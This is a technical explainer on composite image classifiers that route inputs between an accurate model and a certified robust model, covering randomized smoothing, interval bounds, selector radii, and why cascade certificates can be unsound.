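# Composite classifiers that route inputs between an accurate model and a certified model

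## What is a composite classifier, and why build one?

A composite classifier is a machine-learning system that combines two or more classifiers and uses a rule to decide which one's output to return. A classifier takes an input, which is a picture in most of this research, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. Researchers who study robustness usually combine two models with opposite strengths. The accurate model labels ordinary inputs well, but researchers can't prove much about how it behaves when someone tampers with them. The certified model makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, but researchers can often prove that small changes to an input won't change the label it gives. A component or rule called the selector sends each input to one of the two models. Researchers hope to keep most of the accurate model's accuracy and a useful share of the certified model's guarantees.

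### Adversarial examples and perturbation balls

Tampering matters because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) explains that, for an image a neural network labels correctly, an attacker can typically find a change too small for a person to notice that makes the network label it wrongly. A standard tool for finding such changes is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point near the image, repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that most increases the network's error, and pulls the result back if it goes beyond a permitted distance from the original.

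Researchers define that distance with a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. All inputs within a stated distance of a given input make up its perturbation ball, and that distance is the ball's radius. The maximum-change norm (written ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single number in the input. At radius 2/255, the attacker may shift every colour value of every pixel in a picture by up to two steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is straight-line distance, so the attacker can change a few values a lot or many values a little. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a Euclidean radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, or a thousand by 8.

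A guarantee in one norm implies some guarantee in the other. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the maximum-change ball of radius 2/255 around it fits inside a Euclidean ball of radius 0.435 (2/255 times the square root of 3,072). A proof that the label is constant on that Euclidean ball therefore also applies to the maximum-change ball.

### Surviving an attack and holding a certificate

Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, makes a network much harder to fool. But a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because it shows only that one search found nothing. Stronger attacks have later broken many defences that looked sound on publication. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues give an example in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*. They ran 200 steps of PGD from ten random starting points on an image of a handwritten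 eight, against a small network that seemed robust, and the network still classified the worst image they found correctly. An exhaustive search of the same set of allowed perturbations then found an image that the network labelled "two".

A certificate is a proof, or a statement that holds with a stated probability, that a classifier gives the same label everywhere in a perturbation ball around an input. Exact methods always determine whether this is true, but their running time grows exponentially in the worst case. Conservative methods may decline to certify an input even when no perturbation in the ball changes its label. Both kinds of method must be sound, meaning they never certify an input whose label can change inside the ball.

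A network may therefore be robust without anyone being able to prove it. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark that compares training methods on equal terms, includes a network trained against PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. At radius 2/255, the network withstood a strong suite of attacks on 72.41% of test images, but the verifier, allowed 1,000 seconds per image, certified none of the first ten. Nobody knows on how many of the images in that 72.41% the network would withstand every possible attack within the radius.

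### Three ways of certifying

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) groups certification methods into three families: methods that relax the problem into an easier one with looser bounds, networks with a known Lipschitz constant, and randomized smoothing.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest of the relaxations. It passes ranges through the network instead of single values. Mao and colleagues illustrate it with a toy network that computes 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU output lies between 0 and 2. The final output also lies between 0 and 2, so it can never be negative. In a real network, a layer that multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b turns a range with centre μ and half-width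 r into one with centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The input is certified if, at the last layer, the lower bound on the predicted label's score exceeds the upper bound on every other score. IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Its bounds can be loose because intervals don't track how quantities depend on each other. For example, subtracting a number between −1 and 1 from itself yields a range from −2 to 2, although the true answer is 0. Gowal and colleagues found that a network trained to keep these bounds small adapts until they become fairly tight, and the strongest certified training methods for maximum-change balls still build on IBP. For the final count of certified inputs, researchers usually run a slower and more precise verifier on the trained network.

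A Lipschitz constant limits how fast an output can change with the input. If a network has constant L in the Euclidean norm, then moving the input by a distance d moves the vector of output scores by at most L·d. The difference between two scores can change by at most √2 times as much as the vector does, so the prediction stays the same for any input change smaller than M/(L√2), where M is the margin, the top score minus the runner-up. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, were early to certify networks using L and M. A large margin alone does not prove robustness because, as the review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains, a standard network may have a far larger margin than a Lipschitz-bounded one and lose it within a far shorter distance. A small L is not enough either. If training ignored the margin, a network with L = 1 has certificates that are correct but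 nearly worthless, because their radii are close to zero. In 2019 Lipschitz bounds looked too loose for large networks, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report Lipschitz-bounded models with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes.

Randomized smoothing gets its guarantee by replacing the classifier. Take any base classifier f. The smoothed classifier g labels an input by majority vote: it returns whichever label f gives most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ corrupts the input. Let p₁ be the probability that f returns the winning label under this noise and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same label at every point closer than the Euclidean distance

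R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Lumping all rival labels together gives p₂ ≤ 1 − p₁, and the formula shrinks to R = σΦ⁻¹(p₁). With σ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.9 the certified radius is about 0.64.

The proof is easiest to follow with only two labels. An attacker shifts the input by δ, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. We know only that f returned the winning label with probability p₁ before the shift. Among all classifiers with that property, the one whose probability of returning the winning label drops the most splits the input space with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, the probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift, and it stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p₁). Since f might be that classifier, nobody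 can enlarge the radius without knowing more about f.

The short formula certifies no radius when p₁ is at most one half. The longer one still can, as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) highlights. For example, it gives a radius of 0.36σ when p₁ = 0.45 and p₂ = 0.2.

No one can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates them by sampling. Cohen and colleagues drew 100 noisy copies of each input to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to compute a lower confidence bound on p₁. The procedure did not certify the input if the bound was one half or less. They limited the chance of a false certificate to 0.1% for each input. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time. Noise also lowers accuracy. In their ImageNet experiments, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of unmodified images correctly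 at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1. The certificate applies only to g, not to the base classifier f run once on a clean image.

### Measures of accuracy

Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share that it labels correctly, with a certificate that the label stays the same within that radius. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a particular attack. True robust accuracy, which is usually infeasible to compute, lies between the certified and empirical figures.

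Papers on smoothing often report the average certified radius instead, which is the mean certified radius over the test set, with wrongly labelled inputs counted as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that the field should abandon it, and they give a convincing toy example with two equally common labels, noise of σ = 1 and 50 noisy samples per input. A classifier that always returns the same label scores 0.565, although it is wrong half the time. A classifier that finds the right label under noise 90% of the time on every input scores only 0.544. With 100 samples the second classifier scores higher, 0.756 to 0.750, but with 200 it scores lower again, 0.909 to 0.913. A composite could score well on this metric by certifying very large radii on a few easy inputs, so certified accuracy at a fixed radius is safer to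 compare.

### The gap that a composite is meant to close

On CIFAR-10, the seven-layer convolutional network that Mao and colleagues trained in the ordinary way reaches 91.27% natural accuracy. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained the same architecture for certification at a maximum-change radius of 2/255. Their network reached 79.21% natural accuracy, about twelve points lower, and 65.08% certified accuracy, the highest in their comparison of current methods. Its accuracy under attack was 68.39%, so only about 3% of images withstood the attack but could not be certified.

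That figure is the best for deterministic methods, whose certificates hold with certainty. Smoothing competes on the same benchmark when its Euclidean guarantees are converted into maximum-change ones, but its certificates hold only with high probability. The deterministic figures may also be slightly too high. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test set, which inflates the results. They also reached 81.96% natural accuracy with 64.11% certified accuracy, which suggests that the trade-off can be shifted slightly, but not nearly enough to recover 91%.

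Combining the two networks could preserve the standard network's accuracy and the certified network's guarantees. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the standard network makes 873 errors and the certified network makes 2,079, but the certified network has certificates for 6,508 of its correct answers. It provides no useful guarantee on the other 3,492 images, so there is no benefit to accepting its lower accuracy there. Suppose a rule sent exactly the 6,508 certified images to the certified network and the rest to the standard one. Only the standard network could err, so the pair would make at most 873 errors. Its natural accuracy would be at least 91.27%, and its certified accuracy would be 65.08% if an attacker could not change the routing.

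No one can build that rule exactly. It would need the true labels to know which certified labels are right. It would also have to make the same decision throughout the perturbation ball, because an attacker who alters the image also alters the selector's input. Only experiments can show how close a real selector can get to the ideal, and the early reports were encouraging. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) built on a deterministic design by Müller and colleagues from 2021, combining a composite with randomized smoothing. It claimed significant robustness on ImageNet with almost no loss of natural accuracy, and a balance between the two that can be adjusted after training.

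Their design uses hard selection, in which the selector sends each input to exactly one model, whose label is final. A cascade tries its models in a fixed order and moves to the next whenever the current model cannot certify its answer. Blending runs both models on every input and takes a weighted average of their output probabilities, with a weight between 0 and 1 setting the certified model's share. A system with abstention may return no label when its certified path rejects an input, and send the input to a fallback instead, such as a person who looks at the picture.

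## What must be proved before a composite's answer counts as certified?

Hard selection is the simplest design to analyse, because a single formula describes it. Let S be the selector, C the certified model and K the accurate model. The selector outputs 1 to choose C and 0 to choose K, so the composite classifier F returns

F(x) = S(x)·C(x) + (1 − S(x))·K(x).

Labels are class numbers here. F returns C's label when S(x) = 1, because the second term is then zero, and K's label when S(x) = 0, because the first term is zero. Mueller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021) introduced this architecture in *Certify or Predict*. *Robust and Accurate* keeps the formula but applies randomized smoothing to S and C.

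A certificate for F at x means that F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in the ball around x. Here x is the input that F receives, which an attacker may already have altered. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that if any x′ in the ball gets a different label, the certificate at x is unsound, even if F would issue no certificate at x′. The proof therefore has to show that F gives the same label at every point in the ball, with S choosing a model separately at each one.

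### Three ways for the label to stay constant

Let y be the label that F returns at x, and let B be the ball. F is constant on B exactly when, at every point of B, the model that S picks there returns y. This can happen in three ways:

1. S picks C at every point of B, and C returns y at every point.
2. S picks K at every point of B, and K returns y at every point.
3. S picks C at some points and K at others, and both models return y at every point.

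The last condition is slightly stronger than necessary, since C has to return y only at the points where S picks C, and K only where S picks K. But a verifier can rarely compute the boundary between those two regions, so in practice one proves that both models return y on the whole ball. Agreement between C and K at every point is not enough, because if both return "ship" in one half of the ball and "truck" in the other, F changes its label whichever model S picks.

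Usually only the first of these proofs is available, because the other two need a proof about K. Designers choose K for its accuracy and train it without regard to whether anyone can verify it. The code for the *Certify or Predict* design, eth-sri's *ACE*, tries to certify K by default, but its page recommends switching that step off because certifying networks of this size trained this way is "usually neither feasible nor successful". The attack-trained CIFAR-10 network in the previous section had the same problem. A designer could apply randomized smoothing to K, but the noise would reduce the accuracy that was the reason for including K.

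Because the proof doesn't involve K, K can be any network. Mueller and colleagues could therefore attach a small certified network to an existing large one without retraining the large one. In *Robust and Accurate*, K is a large image classifier that runs once per image, while the smoothed parts run on 100,000 noisy copies, so a larger K adds almost nothing to the total compute.

C's certificate doesn't cover S, even when S is computed from C's output. One common selector picks C when C's output probabilities are concentrated on few labels, and K otherwise. Suppose C returns "ship" throughout the ball, with a probability of 0.95 at the centre and 0.6 near the edge. C's label never changes, but the drop in probability may make S switch to K, which might return "truck". Cascades have a similar weakness, and Mangal and colleagues proved that a cascade's certificates can be false even when every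 model in it has a sound certifier.

### The smaller of two radii

Suppose S provably picks C at every point closer to x than a distance R_S, and C provably keeps its label at every point closer than R_C. Take any x′ closer than both. S picks C at x′, so F(x′) = C(x′). C keeps its label, so C(x′) = C(x). S also picks C at x itself, so C(x) = F(x). F therefore has a certified radius of

R_F = min(R_S, R_C).

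In the smoothing example from the previous section, σ = 0.5, C's winning label gets 90% of the noisy copies, and R_C is 0.64. If S picks C on 99% of the copies, R_S is 1.16 and the composite's radius is still 0.64. If S picks C on only 70% of them, R_S is 0.26, and so is the composite's radius, however stable C's label is. An attacker who moves the image by 0.4 might then flip S, and F would return K's label, which has no proven guarantee. The attack might also fail, since R_F is only the distance that the proof covers.

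Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved a version of this rule for a selector that chooses how much noise a smoothed classifier adds to each input. The selector has to be constant only inside the ball. They also had the proofs formalized in Lean, where a computer checks every step. The same argument works when the selector chooses among several models, and they note that it would also work if the models had deterministic certificates and only the selector used smoothing. The selector's radius and the chosen model's radius must then be in the same norm. By the conversion in the previous section, a CIFAR-10 composite keeps a guarantee at a maximum-change radius of 2/255 if its smoothed selector has a Euclidean radius of at least 0.435.

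If C's smoothing certificate fails with probability at most α and the selector S's with probability at most β, then the probability that at least one fails is at most α + β. This holds even if the two failures are related, for example because both tests use the same noisy copies. To keep the overall error rate to at most 0.1%, *Robust and Accurate* tests S and C at 0.05% each. The stricter tests lower the certified radius only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.79σ when all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label.

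The certified radius is zero whenever the selector S picks the accurate model K. If the noisy copies of x don't settle which model S picks, the procedure checks whether K and the certified model C give x the same label. If they do, it returns that label with a radius of zero, because agreement at x doesn't guarantee the same label for nearby inputs. If they don't, it returns no label.

The rule also lets researchers test the parts separately and combine the results. According to the eth-sri page, this gives exactly the same natural and certified accuracy as testing the whole composite. For accuracy under attack, separate testing gives only approximate lower bounds, because a real attacker needs one altered image that both steers S and fools the model S then picks, whereas separate tests may find a different altered image for each. These bounds are usually well below the true figure, according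 to eth-sri.

### Selectors inside language models

Many large language models also contain selectors. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Wang, Gao and colleagues (*CertMoE*, 2026) found that altering the input to two such models sent more than half of the tokens to a different set of experts. They measure the radius by the number of altered tokens. Their method certifies the routing and the prediction separately, then takes the smaller radius and adds the two error probabilities.

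They also don't require the router to pick exactly the same experts throughout the ball. Altered texts may reach different experts, provided that these all come from a larger pool and that the network, restricted to the pool, keeps its prediction. This is close to the case where an attacker can influence the selector but every available model gives the same answer. The proof covers a vote over all the tokens in the text, which summarizes the routing, so a single token might still reach an expert outside the pool.

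On SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, standard attacks broke more than 30% of the certificates from earlier smoothing methods that ignored routing. Wang and colleagues' method reduced that share to as low as zero. They attribute the failures to the router, but that explanation is doubtful for smoothing. Smoothing theorems place no conditions on how the base classifier computes its answer, so a sound smoothing certificate for the whole model already covers every route through it. Such frequent failures suggest that something else also went wrong. Perhaps the attacks targeted the model without its smoothing, or the certificates relied on poor estimates. The routing argument is much stronger for methods such as interval bound propagation, because a certificate based on bounds along only one route gives no guarantee when the input takes another.

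### A ceiling on certified accuracy

If K has no certificates, F can be certified only where C is, so F's certified accuracy at any radius can't exceed C's at that radius. It also can't exceed the certified selection rate, the share of inputs for which S provably sends the whole ball to C. In one ImageNet setting of *Robust and Accurate*, C alone reached 42.2% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1.0, the certified selection rate was 31.8%, and F reached 28.2% certified accuracy.

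This ceiling disappears if several of the models have certificates. Suppose two models each have correct certificates on 600 of 1,000 images, with 300 images in common. A perfect selector could then certify 900. Sun and colleagues state that a limit remains, because the composite does no better on each group of inputs than the model the selector chose for that group. Mangal and colleagues describe a weighted vote among certified models that issues only sound certificates, and they use a thought experiment to show that it can certify more inputs than any of its members.

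When K is an ordinary accurate model, the composite has higher natural accuracy than C, but it adds no certificates and loses some of C's.

### An example with 1,000 images

Suppose C labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly and has certificates for 600 of those. K labels 950 correctly but has no certificates. The selector sends 500 images to each model. The table shows how both models would do on each half.

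| | Images | K is right | C is right | C is right and holds a certificate | S also provably picks C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to C | 500 | 490 | 470 | 460 | 400 |
| Sent to K | 500 | 460 | 330 | 140 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 800 | 600 | 400 |

F classifies 470 images correctly through C and 460 through K, so its natural accuracy is 93%. Its certified accuracy is 40%, because 400 images have both a correct certificate from C and a proof that S picks C throughout the ball. Compared with using C alone, F gains 13 points of natural accuracy and loses 20 points of certified accuracy. Counting all of C's certificates on the images S sends to C, without proving that S picks C throughout the ball, would give 46%, but six of those points would be unproved.

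Of the 200 lost certificates, 140 were lost because the selector S sent the images to K. C is right on all 140, so sending them to C instead would lose no natural accuracy. The other 60 were lost because S picks C but nobody can prove that it does so throughout the ball. A selector that is easier to verify would recover these 60 without changing any label.

F also gets 20 fewer images right than K would alone, and this loss is avoidable too. It comes from the 40 images that S sent to C without a certificate. C is right on 10 of them and K on at least 30, so sending them to K would raise natural accuracy to at least 95% without losing any certificates. In principle, a composite can match K's natural accuracy and still hold certificates. How much accuracy or certification it loses in practice depends on how well the selector sorts the images and how much of the selector's behaviour can be proved.

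### The coin-flip baseline

93% and 40% look like a good compromise between the two models, but a designer could also compromise without looking at the images at all. Suppose the designer flips a biased coin once, before any image arrives, and then uses C for every image with probability p and K for every image otherwise. The choice is the same everywhere, so the selector needs no proof. If a_C and a_K are the natural accuracies of the two models and c_C is C's certified accuracy, the expected results are

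natural accuracy = p·a_C + (1 − p)·a_K, certified accuracy = p·c_C.

As p goes from 0 to 1, these expected values change linearly from K's results to C's. Flipping a separate coin for each image gives the same averages, provided the coin's result applies to the image's whole ball. If the coin were flipped again for each submission, an attacker could keep submitting altered copies of an image until one went to K.

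In the example, the coin reaches 93% natural accuracy when 80p + 95(1 − p) = 93, which gives p = 2/15. Its expected certified accuracy is then 60 × 2/15 = 8%. The composite has 40% at the same natural accuracy, so its selector routes inputs better than the coin does. To reach 40% certified accuracy, the coin needs p = 2/3, which lowers its natural accuracy to 85%, eight points below the composite's.

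A selector that sorts images well can still fall below the line if its stability is hard to prove. If S provably picked C on only 50, rather than 400, of the 460 images, the composite would have 5% certified accuracy, which is lower than the coin's. S would have to provably pick C on 80 of them to match the coin.

The ImageNet result passes this test easily. K alone has 83.4% natural accuracy, C alone has 57.2%, and the composite has 80.0%. A random router with the same natural accuracy as the composite would choose C about 13% of the time and reach 5.5% certified accuracy, while the composite reaches 28.2%.

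A composite must beat the line, but this is a weak test because a single network trained differently can beat it too. On the line between the standard and certified CIFAR-10 networks from the previous section, 81.96% natural accuracy corresponds to 50.2% certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos reached 64.11% certified accuracy at the same natural accuracy with one certified network and no selector.

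## Why is it not enough that one of the models holds a certificate?

A cascade uses its models' certifiers, rather than a separate selector, to choose which model's label to return. It returns the label of the first model in its order that can certify its own prediction at a chosen radius ε. If none can, it returns the last model's label without a certificate. An attacker who alters the input can change which certifiers succeed, and therefore which model is selected.

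In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), Wong, Metzen and colleagues built cascades to get around a side effect of certified training. The training penalty was so strong that it shrank many of a network's filters to exactly zero, leaving much of the network unused. They trained one network, removed the training images it could certify, trained the next on the rest, and repeated this several times.

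The gains looked large. On CIFAR-10 at a maximum-change radius of 2/255, a residual network's certified accuracy rose from 53.9% alone to 63.6% as a cascade, though its natural accuracy fell from 68.3% to 64.1%. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one small network's certified accuracy went from 43.5% to 75.6% at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. The extra certificates seemed just as rigorous, because each network's certifier was sound and an image that one network couldn't certify was passed to the next.

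### Two certificates that contradict each other

Mangal and colleagues proved that this reasoning fails even with only two models and two inputs. The cascade tries model A first, then model B.

1. At an input x, A can't certify its prediction and B certifies the label y. The cascade returns y with a certificate, which promises the label y everywhere within ε of x.
2. At another input x′, within ε of x, A certifies a different label y′. The cascade stops at A and returns y′.

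The cascade's label has changed inside the ball, so its certificate at x was false, even though both models' own certificates hold. B still returns y at x′, but the cascade never reaches B there. A's certificate at x′ covers x, so A also returns y′ at x. A can't certify that label at x because it gives a different label to some other point near x.

A made-up example on a line has the same structure. Let ε be 1, and suppose both certifiers are exact, so a model certifies an input whenever its decision boundary is more than 1 away. A returns "truck" to the left of 0.5 and "ship" to the right. B returns "truck" to the left of −1.2 and "ship" to the right.

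| Input | Model A | Model B | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | truck, boundary 0.5 away, no certificate | ship, boundary 1.2 away, certificate | ship, "certified" |
| −0.8 | truck, boundary 1.3 away, certificate | ship, boundary 0.4 away, no certificate | truck, "certified" |

The two inputs are 0.8 apart, but the cascade gives them different labels and certifies both at radius 1, so both certificates are false. The cascade's decision boundary is at −0.5, where A can no longer certify, and neither model has a boundary there.

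The example also shows that a cascade's certificate can fail in two ways. In the first, some model certifies a wrong label at x′. That certificate also covers x, so the model must disagree with the cascade's answer at x too. In the second, no model certifies at x′, and the cascade returns the last model's uncertified label. If all the models agree at x, only the second kind of failure is possible.

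One model can still have several certifiers. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) applies several smoothing certificates to the same classifier and keeps the largest radius. This is sound because every certificate describes the same function, and it adds almost no computation because the certificates all use the same noisy samples.

### What an attack on real cascades found

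Mangal and colleagues turned the proof into an attack that needs full access to the models. For each image, the attack first finds the models that disagree with the cascade's answer, since only these can certify a different label. It then uses projected gradient descent to search the ball for a point where one of them certifies and every earlier model fails to. It also tries the last model, which only has to give a different label at a point where all earlier models fail to certify. Running the certifiers at every step would be slow, so the attack uses the gaps between the models' output scores instead. On one MNIST cascade, this cut the time for 32 images from 4.34 minutes to 0.06.

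They attacked 15 cascades that Wong and colleagues had published, each with two to seven networks. The table gives the results for the larger convolutional architecture. The figures are percentages of the test set, except in the last column, which gives the share of images counted as certified and correct for which the attack found an adversarial example.

| Dataset and norm | Radius | Best single network, certified accuracy | Cascade, claimed certified accuracy | Cascade, accuracy under attack | Certificates shown to be false |
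|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, maximum-change | 0.1 | 95.55 | 96.27 | 13.27 | 86.37 |
| MNIST, maximum-change | 0.3 | 58.02 | 65.50 | 9.65 | 85.27 |
| MNIST, Euclidean | 1.58 | 43.96 | 74.50 | 35.81 | 51.95 |
| CIFAR-10, maximum-change | 2/255 | 52.65 | 64.87 | 58.15 | 10.47 |
| CIFAR-10, maximum-change | 8/255 | 16.04 | 20.83 | 17.15 | 17.67 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean | 36/255 | 50.26 | 58.72 | 57.17 | 2.70 |

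The worst cases were small MNIST networks. At radius 0.3, the attack broke 88.87% of the certificates on one cascade. At radius 0.1, another cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 96.33% (the abstract gives 97%), but its accuracy under attack was 11.17%. The best network in that cascade, used alone, had sound certificates and correct labels on 95.54% of the images. The cascade's claimed certified accuracy was therefore 0.8 points higher than that network's, but its actual robust accuracy was at least 84 points lower.

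In Mangal and colleagues' results, accuracy under attack is below the certified accuracy of the cascade's best member for seven of the eight MNIST cascades but for none of the seven CIFAR-10 cascades, although they write that this is almost always the case. This doesn't show that the CIFAR-10 cascades are an improvement, because a stronger attack could lower their accuracy. On one MNIST cascade, they also ran the attack with the real certifiers instead of the stand-in, and accuracy fell from 7.67% to 4.93%.

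Wong and colleagues' best-known result, 63.6% on CIFAR-10, was not attacked because the published files for that cascade contained only one network, which left nothing to switch between. The figure still does not count as certified accuracy, since it rests on the same proof as the results that were attacked.

The way the networks were trained probably explains part of the damage on MNIST. Once one network has certified about 95% of the digits, the next ones train on the few that remain and do badly on ordinary digits. An equal vote among the six networks in the 96.33% cascade labels only 61.68% of digits correctly, although its best network alone gets 98.96%. Networks this poor disagree with the good one on many images, and the attack relies on such disagreement. But the CIFAR-10 cascades have the same weakness to a lesser degree, so training can't be the whole explanation.

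### Voting instead of taking the first answer

The sound weighted vote that Mangal and colleagues propose needs only each model's label and certificate. The models' weights add up to 1, and the label with the most weight wins. Let P be the total weight of the models that certify the winning label, U the total weight of all models without a certificate, and Q the total weight of the models that certify some rival label. The vote issues a certificate only if

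P > U + Q for every rival label.

The proof bounds the worst an attacker can do inside the ball. Models that certified the winning label must keep returning it, so the winner keeps at least P votes. Models that certified another label can't change their votes either. Only the uncertified models can, and if they all switched to the same rival, that rival would have at most U + Q votes. This is less than P, so the winner stays the same.

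Their thought experiment has three equally weighted models and 100 inputs. Each model is correct and certified on 50 of them. Two models are certified on each of the first 75 inputs, and none on the last 25. The vote certifies all 75, since two thirds of the weight always beats one third. Three such models can't do better, because they hold 150 certificates in total and the vote needs two for each input. If no two models had certified the same input, the vote would have certified none.

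The example assumes the right overlap, though, and gives no method for training models that have it. In their experiments, neither an equal vote nor a vote with learned weights had higher certified accuracy than the best single network in any of 23 set-ups, including some with networks trained independently of each other. The learned vote usually gave nearly all the weight to one network. Mangal and colleagues say this guarantees a result no worse than the best member, but the learned vote was worse in four set-ups. For independently trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it reached 42.35% and the best single network 46.43%.

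A vote also doesn't help a pair of one accurate model and one certified model. If the certified model has more weight, the vote always matches it. Otherwise, U is at least as large as P, and the vote is never certified.

Another sound option is to certify the combination as if it were one network. Designers average or otherwise combine the members' scores, then apply randomized smoothing or interval bounds to the result. *CEAR* (2026) is a recent ensemble of this kind, and its results suggest that on harder datasets, giving the stronger members more weight works better than taking a geometric median of all the outputs. The certificate covers the whole combination, so no selector is left outside the proof. For an accurate/certified pair, however, smoothing requires running the large accurate model on every noisy copy of the input, and interval bounds must be tight enough for that model to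 be useful.

### Repairing the rule by giving up some radius

The cascade's own idea, which is to trust the certified model when its certificate is strong enough, can be made sound. Let r(x) be the certified radius of the certified model C at x, and let t be a positive threshold. The composite is

F(x) = C(x) if r(x) ≥ t, and K(x) otherwise,

where K is the accurate model. The argument below is a direct derivation from the triangle inequality, not a theorem from the papers on cascades. It needs one condition: r must not change faster than the input moves, so that r(x′) and r(x) never differ by more than the distance between x and x′.

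Suppose r(x) is greater than t, and take any x′ whose distance from x is at most r(x) − t. By the condition, r(x′) is at least r(x) minus that distance, which is at least t. So F still uses C at x′, which means that the selector is safe out to r(x) − t. C's label is safe out to r(x), which is farther, so by the rule of the smaller radius from the previous section F's certified radius is

r(x) − t.

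In the example on a line, A has a radius of 1.3 at −0.8 and the cascade's threshold is 1. The formula gives a radius of 0.3, and the cascade's label changes 0.3 away, at −0.5, so the formula can't be improved in general. The later model in a cascade can also keep a certificate. B answers only while A's radius is below t, and A's radius can't reach t until the input has moved by t − r_A(x). B's answer is therefore safe within the smaller of t − r_A(x) and r_B(x). At the input 0, these are 0.5 and 1.2, so the certified radius is 0.5 rather than the 1 claimed for the cascade.

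If K has no certificates, F has a certificate at radius ε exactly where C has one at radius ε + t, so F's certified accuracy at ε equals C's at ε + t. Wong and colleagues used t = ε in their cascades and counted every input with r(x) ≥ ε as certified, but the correct requirement for the first network in a cascade is r(x) ≥ 2ε. Raising t sends more inputs to K but shrinks the certified radius, and with a small t almost every input goes to C. With the smoothed classifier from earlier sections (σ = 0.5) and t = 0.5, an input on which C's winning label gets 99% of the noisy copies has its radius cut from 1.16 to 0.66. At 90%, the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.14. At 80%, C's radius is below t, so the input goes to K.

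The doubled radius also appears in a theorem. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) studies cascades in which each model answers an input z only if its label is constant within γ of z. If a model's label is constant within 2γ of an unmodified input x, the model gives that label at every point an attacker can reach within γ of x. Blum, Montasser and colleagues proved that such a cascade can be robust at γ on nearly all inputs, even if each model is robust at 2γ on only a small share β of the inputs it was trained for. They also proved that robustness at γ alone is not enough when β is one half or less. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) restates both results.

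Mangal and colleagues list this design among the unsound cascades, but their counterexample doesn't touch its theorem, which makes no promise about any individual input. An earlier model can still give a wrong answer at z, but only if it also mislabels the unmodified input x, so the theorem bounds how often that happens. With T models, each with natural error at most e on the inputs it was trained for, the share of inputs on which an attacker can cause a mistake is at most

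e/β + (1 − β)^T.

For β = 10% and a target of 10%, Blum and colleagues' recipe needs 30 models, each with a natural error of at most 0.5%. The later models must reach this on the inputs that were hard for the earlier ones. The standard CIFAR-10 network described earlier has an error of 8.73% on the whole test set. Blum and colleagues ran no experiments, and at these numbers we can conclude little from the theorem about image classifiers of this quality.

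### Which certified radii can be used this way

The condition on r holds for several kinds of certificate:

- **Exact radii.** The exact radius is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label. Moving x by a distance d can't bring that input closer by more than d.
- **Lipschitz margins.** *ANCER* (2021) states the certificate for any norm: if each output score has Lipschitz constant L, the radius is the margin divided by 2L. Moving the input by d changes the margin by at most 2Ld, so the radius changes by at most d.
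- **Ideal smoothing.** With exact probabilities, a shift of length d lowers Φ⁻¹(p₁) by at most d/σ, as the smoothing proof showed, so the radius σΦ⁻¹(p₁) falls by at most d.
- **Interval bound propagation.** A smaller box inside a larger one produces narrower ranges at every layer. If the method can certify a box of radius r around x, it can certify the box of radius r − d around any point at distance d, because that box lies inside the other.

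A verifier that chooses its approximations separately for each input, or stops after a time limit, may not meet the condition. It might certify x at a large radius and then fail to certify a neighbouring point only because of its approximations or the time limit. The rule would send that neighbour to K, and the proof would be wrong.

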